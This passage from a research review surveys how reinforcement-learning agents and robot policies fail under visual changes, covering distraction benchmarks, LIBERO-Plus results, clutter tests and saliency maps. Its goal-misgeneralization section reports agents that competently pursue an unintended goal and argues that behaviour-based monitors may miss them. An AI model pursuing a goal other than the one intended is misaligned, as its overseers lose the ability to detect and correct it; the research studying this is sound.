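The distractions can stay fixed for a whole episode (one attempt at the task) or change smoothly from frame to frame.

The best methods scored between 800 and 836 on average without distractions. When Stone and colleagues tested these policies, which were trained on clean images, on distracting ones, the top policies lost half their score at a camera strength of 0.2, a colour strength of 0.6 and a background weight below 0.1. It made no difference whether the distractions moved or stood still. A video frame at a tenth of full strength is faint, but the policies had never seen the background change, because every change in the original suite's images reflects a change in something that matters for the task.

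The three strengths are not on a common scale, so the figures do not mean that a background is six times as harmful as a colour. The camera result also reflects the change in geometry.

Training the policies with distractions helped against new backgrounds and, to a lesser extent, new camera positions, but hardly helped with colours. As the number of training videos grew, scores on the training videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off. The linear model of Song and colleagues predicts that the irrelevant features' share of the action keeps shrinking as environments are added, so it overestimates the benefit for these networks.

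Stone and colleagues then trained and tested policies with all three distractions at once. In the "easy" version, with camera and colour strengths of 0.1 and four videos, the best average score was 317 with fixed distractions and 343 with moving ones. In the "medium" version, with strengths of 0.2 and eight videos, it fell to 170 with fixed distractions and 103 with moving ones.

To interpret such low scores, they also trained policies with the camera turned backwards, so that nothing relevant to the task was visible. With moving distractions at medium strength, policies that could see the task barely outperformed those that could not. A score of 103 is therefore close to what a policy can get without seeing anything useful, and does not indicate an eighth of full skill.

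Combining the three distractions lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. One method, which trains on randomly cropped images, kept 0.52 of its clean score with the moving camera alone, 0.91 with changing colours and 0.83 with video backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it should have kept 0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83 = 0.39 of its score with all three, but it kept 0.13. Multiplying the results of separate tests would therefore have overestimated its performance threefold. The combined score was below the product in all 16 comparisons, although sometimes only slightly (0.22 against 0.24 in one). These policies also trained under the distractions, so the shortfall partly reflects how hard the task became to learn.

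Scores without distractions also poorly predicted which method would cope best with them. Two families of learning algorithm had similar scores without distractions, 836 and 820, but scored 182 and 317 in the easy version with fixed distractions.

### One visual change at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues built a side-scrolling game to separate the effects of different visual changes. The agent has to run and jump nearly to the end of a course. The training and test settings in each of 34 pairs differ in exactly one visual parameter. The table averages the pairs within each category.

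| What changed in the picture | Success in training picture | Success in changed picture | Loss of distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 20.8% |
| Colour of the course | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4.0% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30.5% |
| Extra characters and shapes | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| The agent's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2.4% |

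Recolouring the course from cyan to red barely reduced how far the agents got, but it cut their success rate by almost two thirds. The agents kept running and failed at a few places where they needed visual information. Scoring partial progress would have hidden most of the drop in success.

Cherepanov and colleagues also report that a policy that holds down the "right" and "jump" buttons without looking at the screen completes the course 59% of the time, though it earns a far lower reward than the trained agents because jumping reduces the reward. Agents facing a filter or a new lighting effect completed the course much less often than this blind policy, which means that the changed image was actively misleading them.

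Results varied widely within each category, which the averages do not show. Agents trained on a plain black background succeeded 99% less often against visual noise and 92% less often against plain purple. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds succeeded only 19% less often when the backgrounds became purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds succeeded no less often on a new photograph. Adding game characters in 27 different designs did not reduce success, but adding seven shapes that looked just like the agent reduced it by 92%. A policy could therefore pass a test with a few random objects but fail beside an object that resembles its own gripper.

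These figures somewhat overstate the agents' robustness. For each training run, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the best value the agent ever reached on the changed images, and a developer could not pick that point in training without access to the test. The filter that rotated every hue by 180 degrees removed 99% of successes, and lost information does not explain this because the shapes stayed visible. Some other filters may have destroyed information that any player would need.

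### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different outcome, in which the agent keeps its skill but uses it to go to the wrong place. Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

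Moving the coin in CoinRun changes what the agent should do as well as the image. But the rules and the reward stay the same, and the error comes from a spurious feature. In training, "go right" and "go to the coin" earned identical rewards.

Several follow-up tests narrowed down what the agent had learned. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right and not looking for the wall where the coin had always stood. By contrast, the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, assigned its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

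Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or dies. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one causes accidents. A monitor that looks for hesitant or erratic movement may catch an agent that has lost its skill, but it may miss the CoinRun agent, which moves exactly as it did in training.

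Goal misgeneralization can be defined precisely by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing some reward, not necessarily the intended one, or that it was following a fixed set of responses with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but the first explanation fits better. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger worlds, so for now it is more useful for clarifying the concept than for testing policies.

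A raw success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained in the standard way got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way to the end. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

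Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept using the location as a cue until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region. It is therefore hard to predict how much variation a new task will need.

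Another of their mazes has no positional cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the experimenters then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

### Scores on the standard benchmarks

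Researchers usually test proposed remedies on one of two shared benchmarks, the Distracting Control Suite or the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which uses the same family of simulated bodies as the Distracting Control Suite. Agents train in a single fixed scene. The test then recolours the background, floor and body, or puts natural videos in the background, without moving the camera. Both kinds of change have an easy and a hard version. Other benchmarks, including the later dataset DMC-VB, also add distractors without changing the dynamics.

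*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) left out the easy colour test because earlier work had already solved it. The hard video test has lasted longer, and results on it from *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) show uneven progress. DrQ (2020) and SVEA (2021) are training methods.

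| Task, hard video backgrounds | DrQ | SVEA | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 168 | 510 | 807 | 845 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 54 | 353 | 910 | 490 |
| Keep a walker standing | 278 | 814 | 955 | 971 |

Agents can now do these tasks well in front of moving video, though not always with the same method. The new method's lead on the first and third tasks is small compared with the differences in scores between papers. For example, Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, report a score of 401 for SVEA on the cart task, 109 points lower than the figure above.

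Papers also differ in what the agent can learn from the distracting scenes before it is tested. Zhou and colleagues report a score of 773 on the cart task for their own method, but the agent first practises for 400,000 steps in those scenes and uses the rewards it receives there. Without those rewards, the score is 145. A robot that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen has had no practice there and receives no rewards.

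A method can also score high because the test resembles its training. Many methods train on images blended with photographs, and the benchmark tests them on scenes with videos in the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, note that how well an agent generalizes depends heavily on which image alterations it trained with. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended the benchmark to rotated and shifted images. On the finger task with strongly rotated images, DrQ scored 59, while a method trained on rotated images scored 862.

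The second benchmark, *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is broader, covering walking robots, robot arms, a dexterous hand, indoor navigation and driving. It varies appearance, lighting and camera view, but also the layout of the scene and the body of the robot, so a low overall score is not necessarily a failure of vision. No method did best everywhere. One that concentrates on the most influential pixels coped best with large camera changes on the hand tasks, but did badly in driving and indoor navigation, where the agent sees from its own viewpoint and its body is out of view. Every method did poorly when agents trained on highways were tested on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts.

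In driving experiments by Yuan and colleagues, DrQ seemed to cope fairly well with new weather and lighting. They suspect that its training had collapsed, leaving an agent that responds to every image in much the same way. Such an agent is little affected by rain because it barely responds to anything in the image, including the road, so a high robustness score doesn't always mean that a policy has learned its task.

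Difficulty labels are also relative. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same driving test and notes that even the test's weakest level is a hard shift, because training includes nothing like its lighting and weather.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores, comparing nine methods under RL-ViGen's rules with ten training runs each. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, averaged over seven kinds of visual change, the paper's own method scored highest, at 777.6. A method from 2022 came second with 752.0, so the best average had risen 3.4% in four years. The lowest score was 599.1, for TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by predicting several steps ahead. In such an agent, an error in interpreting the image distorts the first prediction, and each later prediction builds on the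 one before.

Averaging over kinds of change also hides the worst failures here. TD-MPC2 had a respectable average of 599.1, but it kept only about 5% of the full score when videos covered the entire background. The best method on that test kept 79%.

Robot arm tasks are still far harder. On four of them, including opening a door and lifting a cube, the new method averaged 131.8, the runner-up 91.8 and TD-MPC2 40.2. Excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results reduces the new method's lead from 44% to 16%, which suggests that a minority of very good runs produced much of it. On the door task, the new method's standard deviation (201.6) was larger than its mean (143.9). Park and colleagues add that rotating the camera still causes problems, because their method handles changes in appearance but not in geometry.

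### What simulated pictures cannot show

Most of these agents are small networks that learned from scratch in a scene that never varied, using images as small as 64 or 84 pixels across. The experiments convincingly show that training on a reward does not by itself produce invariance. They do not measure how often a large policy would fail if it started from a pretrained network and learned from demonstrations in many rooms. Such a policy could be much less sensitive to a change in wall color and still rely on shortcuts that no simulated test checks for.

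The visual changes are also simpler than real ones. A video pasted behind a simulated walker casts no light on it, whereas a real window brightens one side of every object on a table and adds reflections to the shiny ones. By design, these experiments exclude changes that affect both the image and the physics. Rain, for example, darkens a road and lengthens the braking distance, so a car that drives exactly as it would on a dry day may crash even though it passes the test for invariance.

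Few of these studies check their results on hardware. Park and colleagues leave this to future work. Zhou and colleagues recorded a real, remote-controlled two-armed robot grasping an apple, with added fruit in the background, a blue light or altered lighting. Their method helped a network infer the robot's actions from these recordings. The network never controlled the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would have picked up the apple under the network's control.

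## Tests of general-purpose robot policies, simulated and physical

Unlike the small agents in these simulations, vision-language-action models are pretrained and learn from varied demonstrations. The best now perform well with new backgrounds and lighting in one widely used simulator. They do worse when the camera moves or the table is crowded with objects, and in trials on physical robots even a change of lighting has caused large drops in performance.

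### Seven changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO is a collection of 40 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The standard test does not separate training scenes from test scenes. *Flex-π* (2026), which introduces a new robot policy, points out that the test therefore mainly measures how well a model has fitted its demonstrations.

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues released in October 2025, alters seven aspects of these tasks: the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the textures of the table and walls, the sharpness of the image, and the layout of the objects. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and dropped those that all or a large majority of their models solved, which left 10,030. Dropping the easy tasks made little difference to the results, though it could have exaggerated the models' fragility.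 OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the openly released model OpenVLA, succeeded in 59.7% of the camera tasks before the selection and 56.4% after it.

The table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten models, before the selection. π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and π0-FAST is a variant that encodes movements differently.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
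|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

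OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by 4.7 percentage points with new backgrounds, 37.4 with camera changes and 59.9 with new starting poses. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted robustness to these changes. UniVLA beat π0-FAST by almost ten points on the original tasks, but succeeded in 4.3% of the tasks with camera changes, compared with 66.4% for π0-FAST.

The two most harmful changes, a new starting pose and a moved camera, are not purely visual. A new starting pose calls for a different movement, and moving the camera changes the geometry of the image. The camera changes are also large, with some swinging the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and others moving it up to twice as far away. The results therefore don't show the effect of a slight bump to the camera.

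### Robustness that comes from ignoring an input

OpenVLA-OFT receives images from an outside camera and from one on the robot's wrist, and the camera test moves only the outside one. The full model succeeded in 59.7% of the camera tasks, while a version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. Much of the full model's apparent tolerance of new viewpoints therefore came from the wrist camera.

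To test how well a policy could work from the wrist view alone, Fei and colleagues replaced images with black frames. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero. When only the outside view was black, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of tasks. They argue that changes in lighting did so little harm to models with a wrist camera because the close-up view stays fairly stable. Models that had only the outside camera, such as OpenVLA, often lost more than 60 points when the lighting changed. A wrist camera is an advantage, but the camera test does not show how a policy would perform if that camera were knocked out of place.

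Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' success rates by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. This result is easy to misread, because the models might have understood the new wording or might have largely ignored the instructions. Fei and colleagues tested this by deleting the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT then did about as well as before on the group of LIBERO tasks that differ in which object to fetch, and its success rate fell substantially only on long tasks with several stages.

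When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the trials examined, the arm successfully fetched the original object instead. This is probably because each training scene was paired with one task, so the policy could identify the task from the image alone. Such a policy would score well on a test that only rewords instructions. To detect the fault, a test must also include changes that should alter the action, such as a different goal or a moved target, which lowered several models' success far more than added objects did.

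### Combined changes and varied training data

A robot in use may meet a new camera angle and new lighting on the same day. Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. They pool the successes from four conditions (no change, the first change, the second, and both) and compute

Δ = p(both | success) − p(first | success) · p(second | success)

where p(first | success) is the share of successes in which the first change was present, alone or with the second. Suppose the policy keeps a fraction a of its original success rate under the first change, b under the second and c under both. The formula then simplifies to

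Δ = (c − ab) / (1 + a + b + c)²

so a negative Δ means that the two changes together do more harm than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values. The numbers look small even when the loss is not. A policy with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 should keep 0.48 of its success under both changes. If it keeps only 0.40, Δ is −0.01.

Unlike the policies in the Distracting Control Suite, OpenVLA-OFT had trained only on the original scenes, so harder training cannot explain this shortfall.

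Training on varied scenes helped a great deal where the new data covered the change being tested. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes, kept the replays that succeeded, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 of them. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. About half of that gain came from the camera tasks, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the policy had seen views very close to those in the test.

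Replaying a recorded movement works only if the correct movement stays the same, so the new data contained no new starting poses. Success on tasks with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Training on altered demonstrations also does not guarantee a high score on the camera tasks. *FAVR* (2026) trained a policy on 14,347 such demonstrations and reached 70.4%, compared with 68.4% for its baseline.

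### Scores in late 2026

Overall scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen to around 90%. *Flex-π* reports 88.6% for its own policy and lists 89.0% for Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA pretrained on about 38,100 hours of data. A version given extra context scored 91.4%. Without the pretraining, Qwen-RobotManip scored 78.3%, so the large and varied robot dataset seems to have helped considerably.

Two other results are not directly comparable because they were calculated differently. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% for a world-action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change, and 85.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0. A month earlier, Kim and colleagues reported 69.1% for their best method. Their figure is the plain average over four visual changes (camera, lighting, background and noise), and their policy uses only the outside camera. It succeeded in 81.6% of the unchanged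 tasks, so the visual changes lowered its success rate by 12.5 points. The same average for π0.5 is about 89%, but π0.5 also had a wrist camera.

The 87.8% total is doubtful. *ΔWAM* defines it as all successes divided by all trials, but weighting its seven separate scores by the number of LIBERO-Plus tasks of each kind gives 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, almost exactly the published figure. Unless the new model faced a different mix of tasks, it was about three points behind π0.5 rather than two points ahead.

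Papers also report different scores for the same model. *ResWAM* (2026), from November, lists π0.5 at 65.8%, twenty points below the figure in *ΔWAM*. For the older π0, *ΔWAM* gives both the original score of 53.6% and a score of 69.4% from a rerun, in which success on the camera tasks rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. Differences in fine-tuning may explain some of this, and a known fault in the benchmark's code may also contribute. *ELMO* (2026) explains that the code can take the instruction from a file name and leave labels for the camera or starting pose at the end, so the policy gets an odd instruction as well as a new view. *ELMO* removes these labels. *Flex-π* fixed the fault for the three models it ran, including π0.5, but quotes the other scores as published.

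Some papers report results on only part of the benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.1% on a fixed sample of 1,506 tasks, where chance alone could shift a score by about two points. *CIALLO* (2026) and *Faster-WAM* (2026) report 80.8% and 78.3%, and both compare their results with baselines from other papers. A lead of one or two points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one policy is better.

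The separate scores are more informative. *Leap-VLA* (2026), another November paper, reports an unremarkable 69.2% overall but an unusual pattern.

| Policy (success, %) | Overall | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as listed in *ΔWAM* | 85.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| π0.5, as listed in *ResWAM* | 65.8 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 71.1 | 92.8 | 86.2 | 48.0 | 79.4 |
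| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 58.4 |
| *ResWAM* | 81.1 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 89.9 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 85.6 | 83.2 |
| Yu and colleagues (sample) | 81.1 | 80.8 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 84.5 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | – | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | – |

The strongest policies almost always succeed under new backgrounds and lighting in LIBERO-Plus. The lowest scores mostly involve geometry: the camera for π0.5 and ResWAM, the layout for ΔWAM, and the starting pose for the policy of Yu and colleagues. Leap-VLA is an exception, as it handles a moved camera comparatively well but fails almost half the time under new lighting. Its paper attributes this to the policy relying on shape and motion but overfitting to the colours and brightness of its training images. The overall score alone does not show which policies are sensitive to lighting.

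*Leap-VLA* also reports results by task difficulty, which Fei and colleagues graded by how many of four older models had solved each task. Leap-VLA's policy solved 53.3% of the tasks that none of the four had solved, but failed about a fifth of the tasks that all four had solved.

Methods designed for camera changes may be able to handle even large ones. A policy in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) failed only 101 of the 1,599 camera tasks in its first training run, many of them at the widest angles. Its training had included comparable views, so the tasks did not test entirely unfamiliar ones.

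### Clutter as confusion and as obstruction

LIBERO-Plus suggests that unneeded objects do little harm to several models, but results differ on crowded tables. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 cluttered scenes in SIMPLER, a simulator that places simulated objects and robot arms in front of backgrounds from real scenes. They added 1 to 12 objects to each scene from a set of 61. The six tasks included lifting a can of cola, stacking cubes and moving a carrot.

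An earlier simulated benchmark, Colosseum (2024), varied distractors, lighting, camera position and background textures one at a time, and found that each could reduce success. Rasouli and colleagues object that the benchmark treats distractors as a single factor, whatever their number or arrangement. They measure clutter by combining local variation in colour, contrast and orientation at several scales, using a formula from research on human vision. They apply the formula to both the robot's view and a view from above, because the robot's camera can miss hidden objects that are still in the way.

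The table covers the three policies that they tested on all six tasks.

| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching an added object | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |

π0 lost about a third of its successes and SpatialVLA almost three fifths. For anyone who cares what the arm hits, the collision-free column is the more important one. π0 completed its task in nearly half of the scenes, but did so without touching an added object in fewer than one in ten.

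Clutter can make a policy fail by confusing it about which object to grasp, which is a visual fault, or by blocking the arm, which then has to take a different path. Rasouli and colleagues left a gap around the target to limit obstruction, but the collision rates show that they did not eliminate it. They also removed objects that would make the instruction ambiguous and rejected scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden.

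Their figures give some indication of how much obstruction contributed to the failures. π0 touched an added object in about 80% of its successful trials and 87% of its failed ones, SpatialVLA in 65% and 69%, and CogACT in 79% and 95%. If collisions caused most of the failures, they should have been much rarer among the successes. CogACT's figures fit that explanation better than the other two models' do. The comparison is crude, because a light brush counts the same as a hard knock, and an arm that heads for the wrong object may hit others on the way.

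Some failed trials also gave direct evidence of confusion, with the robot picking up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or a blue tin of meat instead of a green can of lemonade. In others, π0's gripper never came within half a metre of the target. CogACT usually got closer but more often failed to grasp. A simulator could separate visual confusion from physical obstruction by drawing the extra objects without giving them physical bodies, so that the arm could pass through them. Rasouli and colleagues did not run that test.

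Partly hiding the target also lowered success, which fell steeply until about 20% of the target was out of view and then levelled off for most policies. SpatialVLA's success fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion. Increasing the number of objects beyond five changed success little.

The three policies often failed in different scenes. The best single policy succeeded in only 48% of the scenes, but at least one of the three succeeded in about 67%. If their failures had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 79%, so some scenes are hard for all three. Still, a second policy of a different design would share fewer of the first policy's failures than an identical copy would. To benefit from this, the robot would need a way to choose the right policy for each scene.

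Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm with π0, which they fine-tuned on 42 demonstrations per skill without distractors. They ran 216 trials with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 added objects. Success again fell as clutter increased, and the robot sometimes went for the wrong object with only one distractor present. Overall, it succeeded in 47% of trials and collided with something in 38%. Collisions were much rarer than in simulation, where the scenes were denser.

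Adding 45 demonstrations per skill with distractors present raised success from 47% to 65% and collision-free success from 33% to 48%. The collision rate fell from 38% to 27%, but failures to grasp fell only from 29% to 23%. The second policy had about twice as many demonstrations as the first, and it was not compared with a policy given the same number of extra demonstrations on a clear table. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional data rather than the distractors.

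### Lighting, backgrounds and new objects on physical robots

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested policies under changed lighting and with added objects on a two-armed robot with human-like hands. These policies are not general-purpose. Each learned from about 200 demonstrations, using image features from a pretrained network that stayed fixed. The best of these networks, CAIP, had learned mainly from about 32,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands.

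Each figure below is a percentage from 12 trials with CAIP. Twelve trials scored only as success or failure could not produce values such as 68.75%, so the scores must include partial credit.

| Task | Normal scene | Extra lamp | Dimmer light | Two added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 75 | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| Dispense soap | 100 | 94 | 75 | 85 |
| Fold shorts | 69 | 35 | 21 | 40 |
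| Average | 81 | 51 | 43 | 53 |

The extra lamp cast shadows across the workspace, and the added objects were a red book and a multicoloured toy tower. Each of these ordinary changes cut the robot's average score by between a third and a half. The harm varied greatly between tasks, so testing on the soap dispenser alone would have made the robot seem far more robust than it was.

The choice of pretrained network made a large difference. With MVP, an older network, success on the soap task fell from 94% in the normal scene to 8% under the extra lamp, although the rest of the policy and its training data were the same. When objects were added, a third network kept a larger share of its original average than CAIP did (79% against 65%), but that average was only 36%.

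Large pretrained policies can fail in much the same way. *ΔWAM* compares its policy with π0.5 on two physical robots, under coloured light and with new tabletop backgrounds. On a task of moving ingredients in a given order, π0.5's average progress score fell from 0.73 out of 1 under standard conditions to 0.53 under red light, 0.10 under green light and 0.10 with a new background. On a whiteboard-wiping task, the new background lowered π0.5's score from 0.57 to 0.10 and that of the paper's own policy from 0.80 to 0.20. Each average comes from only three trials, and developers of a rival policy ran the comparison. Even so, π0.5's losses are hard to reconcile with its success rates in LIBERO-Plus of 97% under new lighting and 95% with new backgrounds.

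Kim and colleagues tested more specifically for a shortcut by pairing each target colour with one camera viewpoint in the demonstrations, then swapping the pairings. After the swap, a standard VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and carried out the task associated with the viewpoint in 47.2%. Spurious features redirected a physical arm much as they did in simulation and in the experiment by Xing and colleagues. On separate tasks without this correlation, the same kind of policy's success rate fell from 84.1% to 48.3% under the kinds of changes that their method trains for, but only to 64.0% under changes such as cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter.

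Some recent policies are more robust. *Flex-π* describes trials on a two-armed robot with unfamiliar objects and heavy clutter. Its policy lost 4.7 points of task completion on average, compared with 26.7 for ManiFlow, a policy that also receives depth measurements. π0.5 lost 25.6 points when it had to pack and zip an unfamiliar soft bag. Another policy, Fast-WAM, lost little, but only because its task completion was already close to zero. These losses don't measure sensitivity to distractors alone, because the trials also changed the objects to be handled, and a different bag may need a different grip.

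### Agreement between simulators and physical robots

A simulator is useful for choosing between policies if it ranks them as physical trials would, even if its success rates are too high. Rasouli and colleagues chose SIMPLER because its developers had found that policies' performance in its scenes correlated highly with their performance in the corresponding physical scenes. Their own trials support this only in part, because clutter lowered π0's success in both settings, but they tested no other policy on hardware and so could not compare rankings.

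The same policies can rank in opposite orders in different simulators. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, Fast-WAM averages 91.8% and π0.5 79.8%. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* reports 51.5% for Fast-WAM and 85.7% for π0.5. One possible reason is that the RoboTwin models usually train on thousands of demonstrations with randomized scenes, so the randomized half of the test differs little from their training data.

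Physical trials so far support the LIBERO-Plus ranking, but not decisively. *Flex-π* reports that Fast-WAM was not competitive on any physical task tested. In *ΔWAM*, π0.5 did better than Fast-WAM on two physical tasks, equally well on one and slightly worse on another, despite its 34-point lead in the simulator.

A policy's particular weaknesses transfer even less well. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of change as LIBERO-Plus to two-armed tasks. Under new lighting, π0.5 succeeds in 49.6% of RoboTwin 2.0-Plus trials, about half its rate in LIBERO-Plus. The policy introduced in *ΔWAM* does better in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus when the layout changes, succeeding in 91.3% of trials compared with 58.4% in LIBERO-Plus. Camera changes are difficult in both benchmarks, and no policy listed for RoboTwin 2.0-Plus exceeds 46% on them.

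None of these studies tested several policies under the same visual changes both in a simulator and on a physical robot. That experiment would need matching simulated and physical scenes for every change, with the same lamp in the same place and the same objects on the table. Until someone runs it, a high simulated score for lighting or backgrounds is a reason to test a policy on a physical robot, but a poor substitute for that test.

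## Searching a policy for hidden dependence before deployment

A benchmark such as LIBERO-Plus applies a fixed list of changes, so it can only expose dependence on things its designers thought to change. Developers can look for other dependences before a robot is deployed by inspecting what the policy responds to, or by searching a large space of conditions for ones that make it fail. Inspection requires few new scenes, but developers can easily misread the results. A search finds actual failures, though only among the conditions it covers.

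### Saliency maps and a planted shortcut

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make saliency maps by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the policy's output changes. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the score is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where I is the original image, I′ is the image with the patch blurred, and π_u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the policy computes just before it turns them into probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives a heat map. They blur the patch instead of painting over it because a grey square would add edges and colours of its own.

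Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal a shortcut by planting one. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values there and had to learn from the game itself. All the agents matched or beat human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two kinds in all three games.

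The maps also helped some non-experts. Thirty-one students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 11 chose the control agent and 15 the overfit one. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 the overfit one.

This was an easy case, because the hints were separate from the rest of the game and the researchers knew where to look. Anyone who already suspected the hint pixels could also have tested them by scrambling them and watching the agent fail, so a map is most useful when nobody yet knows which pixels to suspect.

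### Maps mistaken for explanations

Researchers often skip that second step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind, using versions of Atari games that let them edit the game's state instead of the pixels. In Breakout, agents often tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. But the highlight faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

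In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell to varying degrees, which showed that it did depend on the score, as with the scoreboard in Sonic. But the maps looked much the same however much performance fell, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27.

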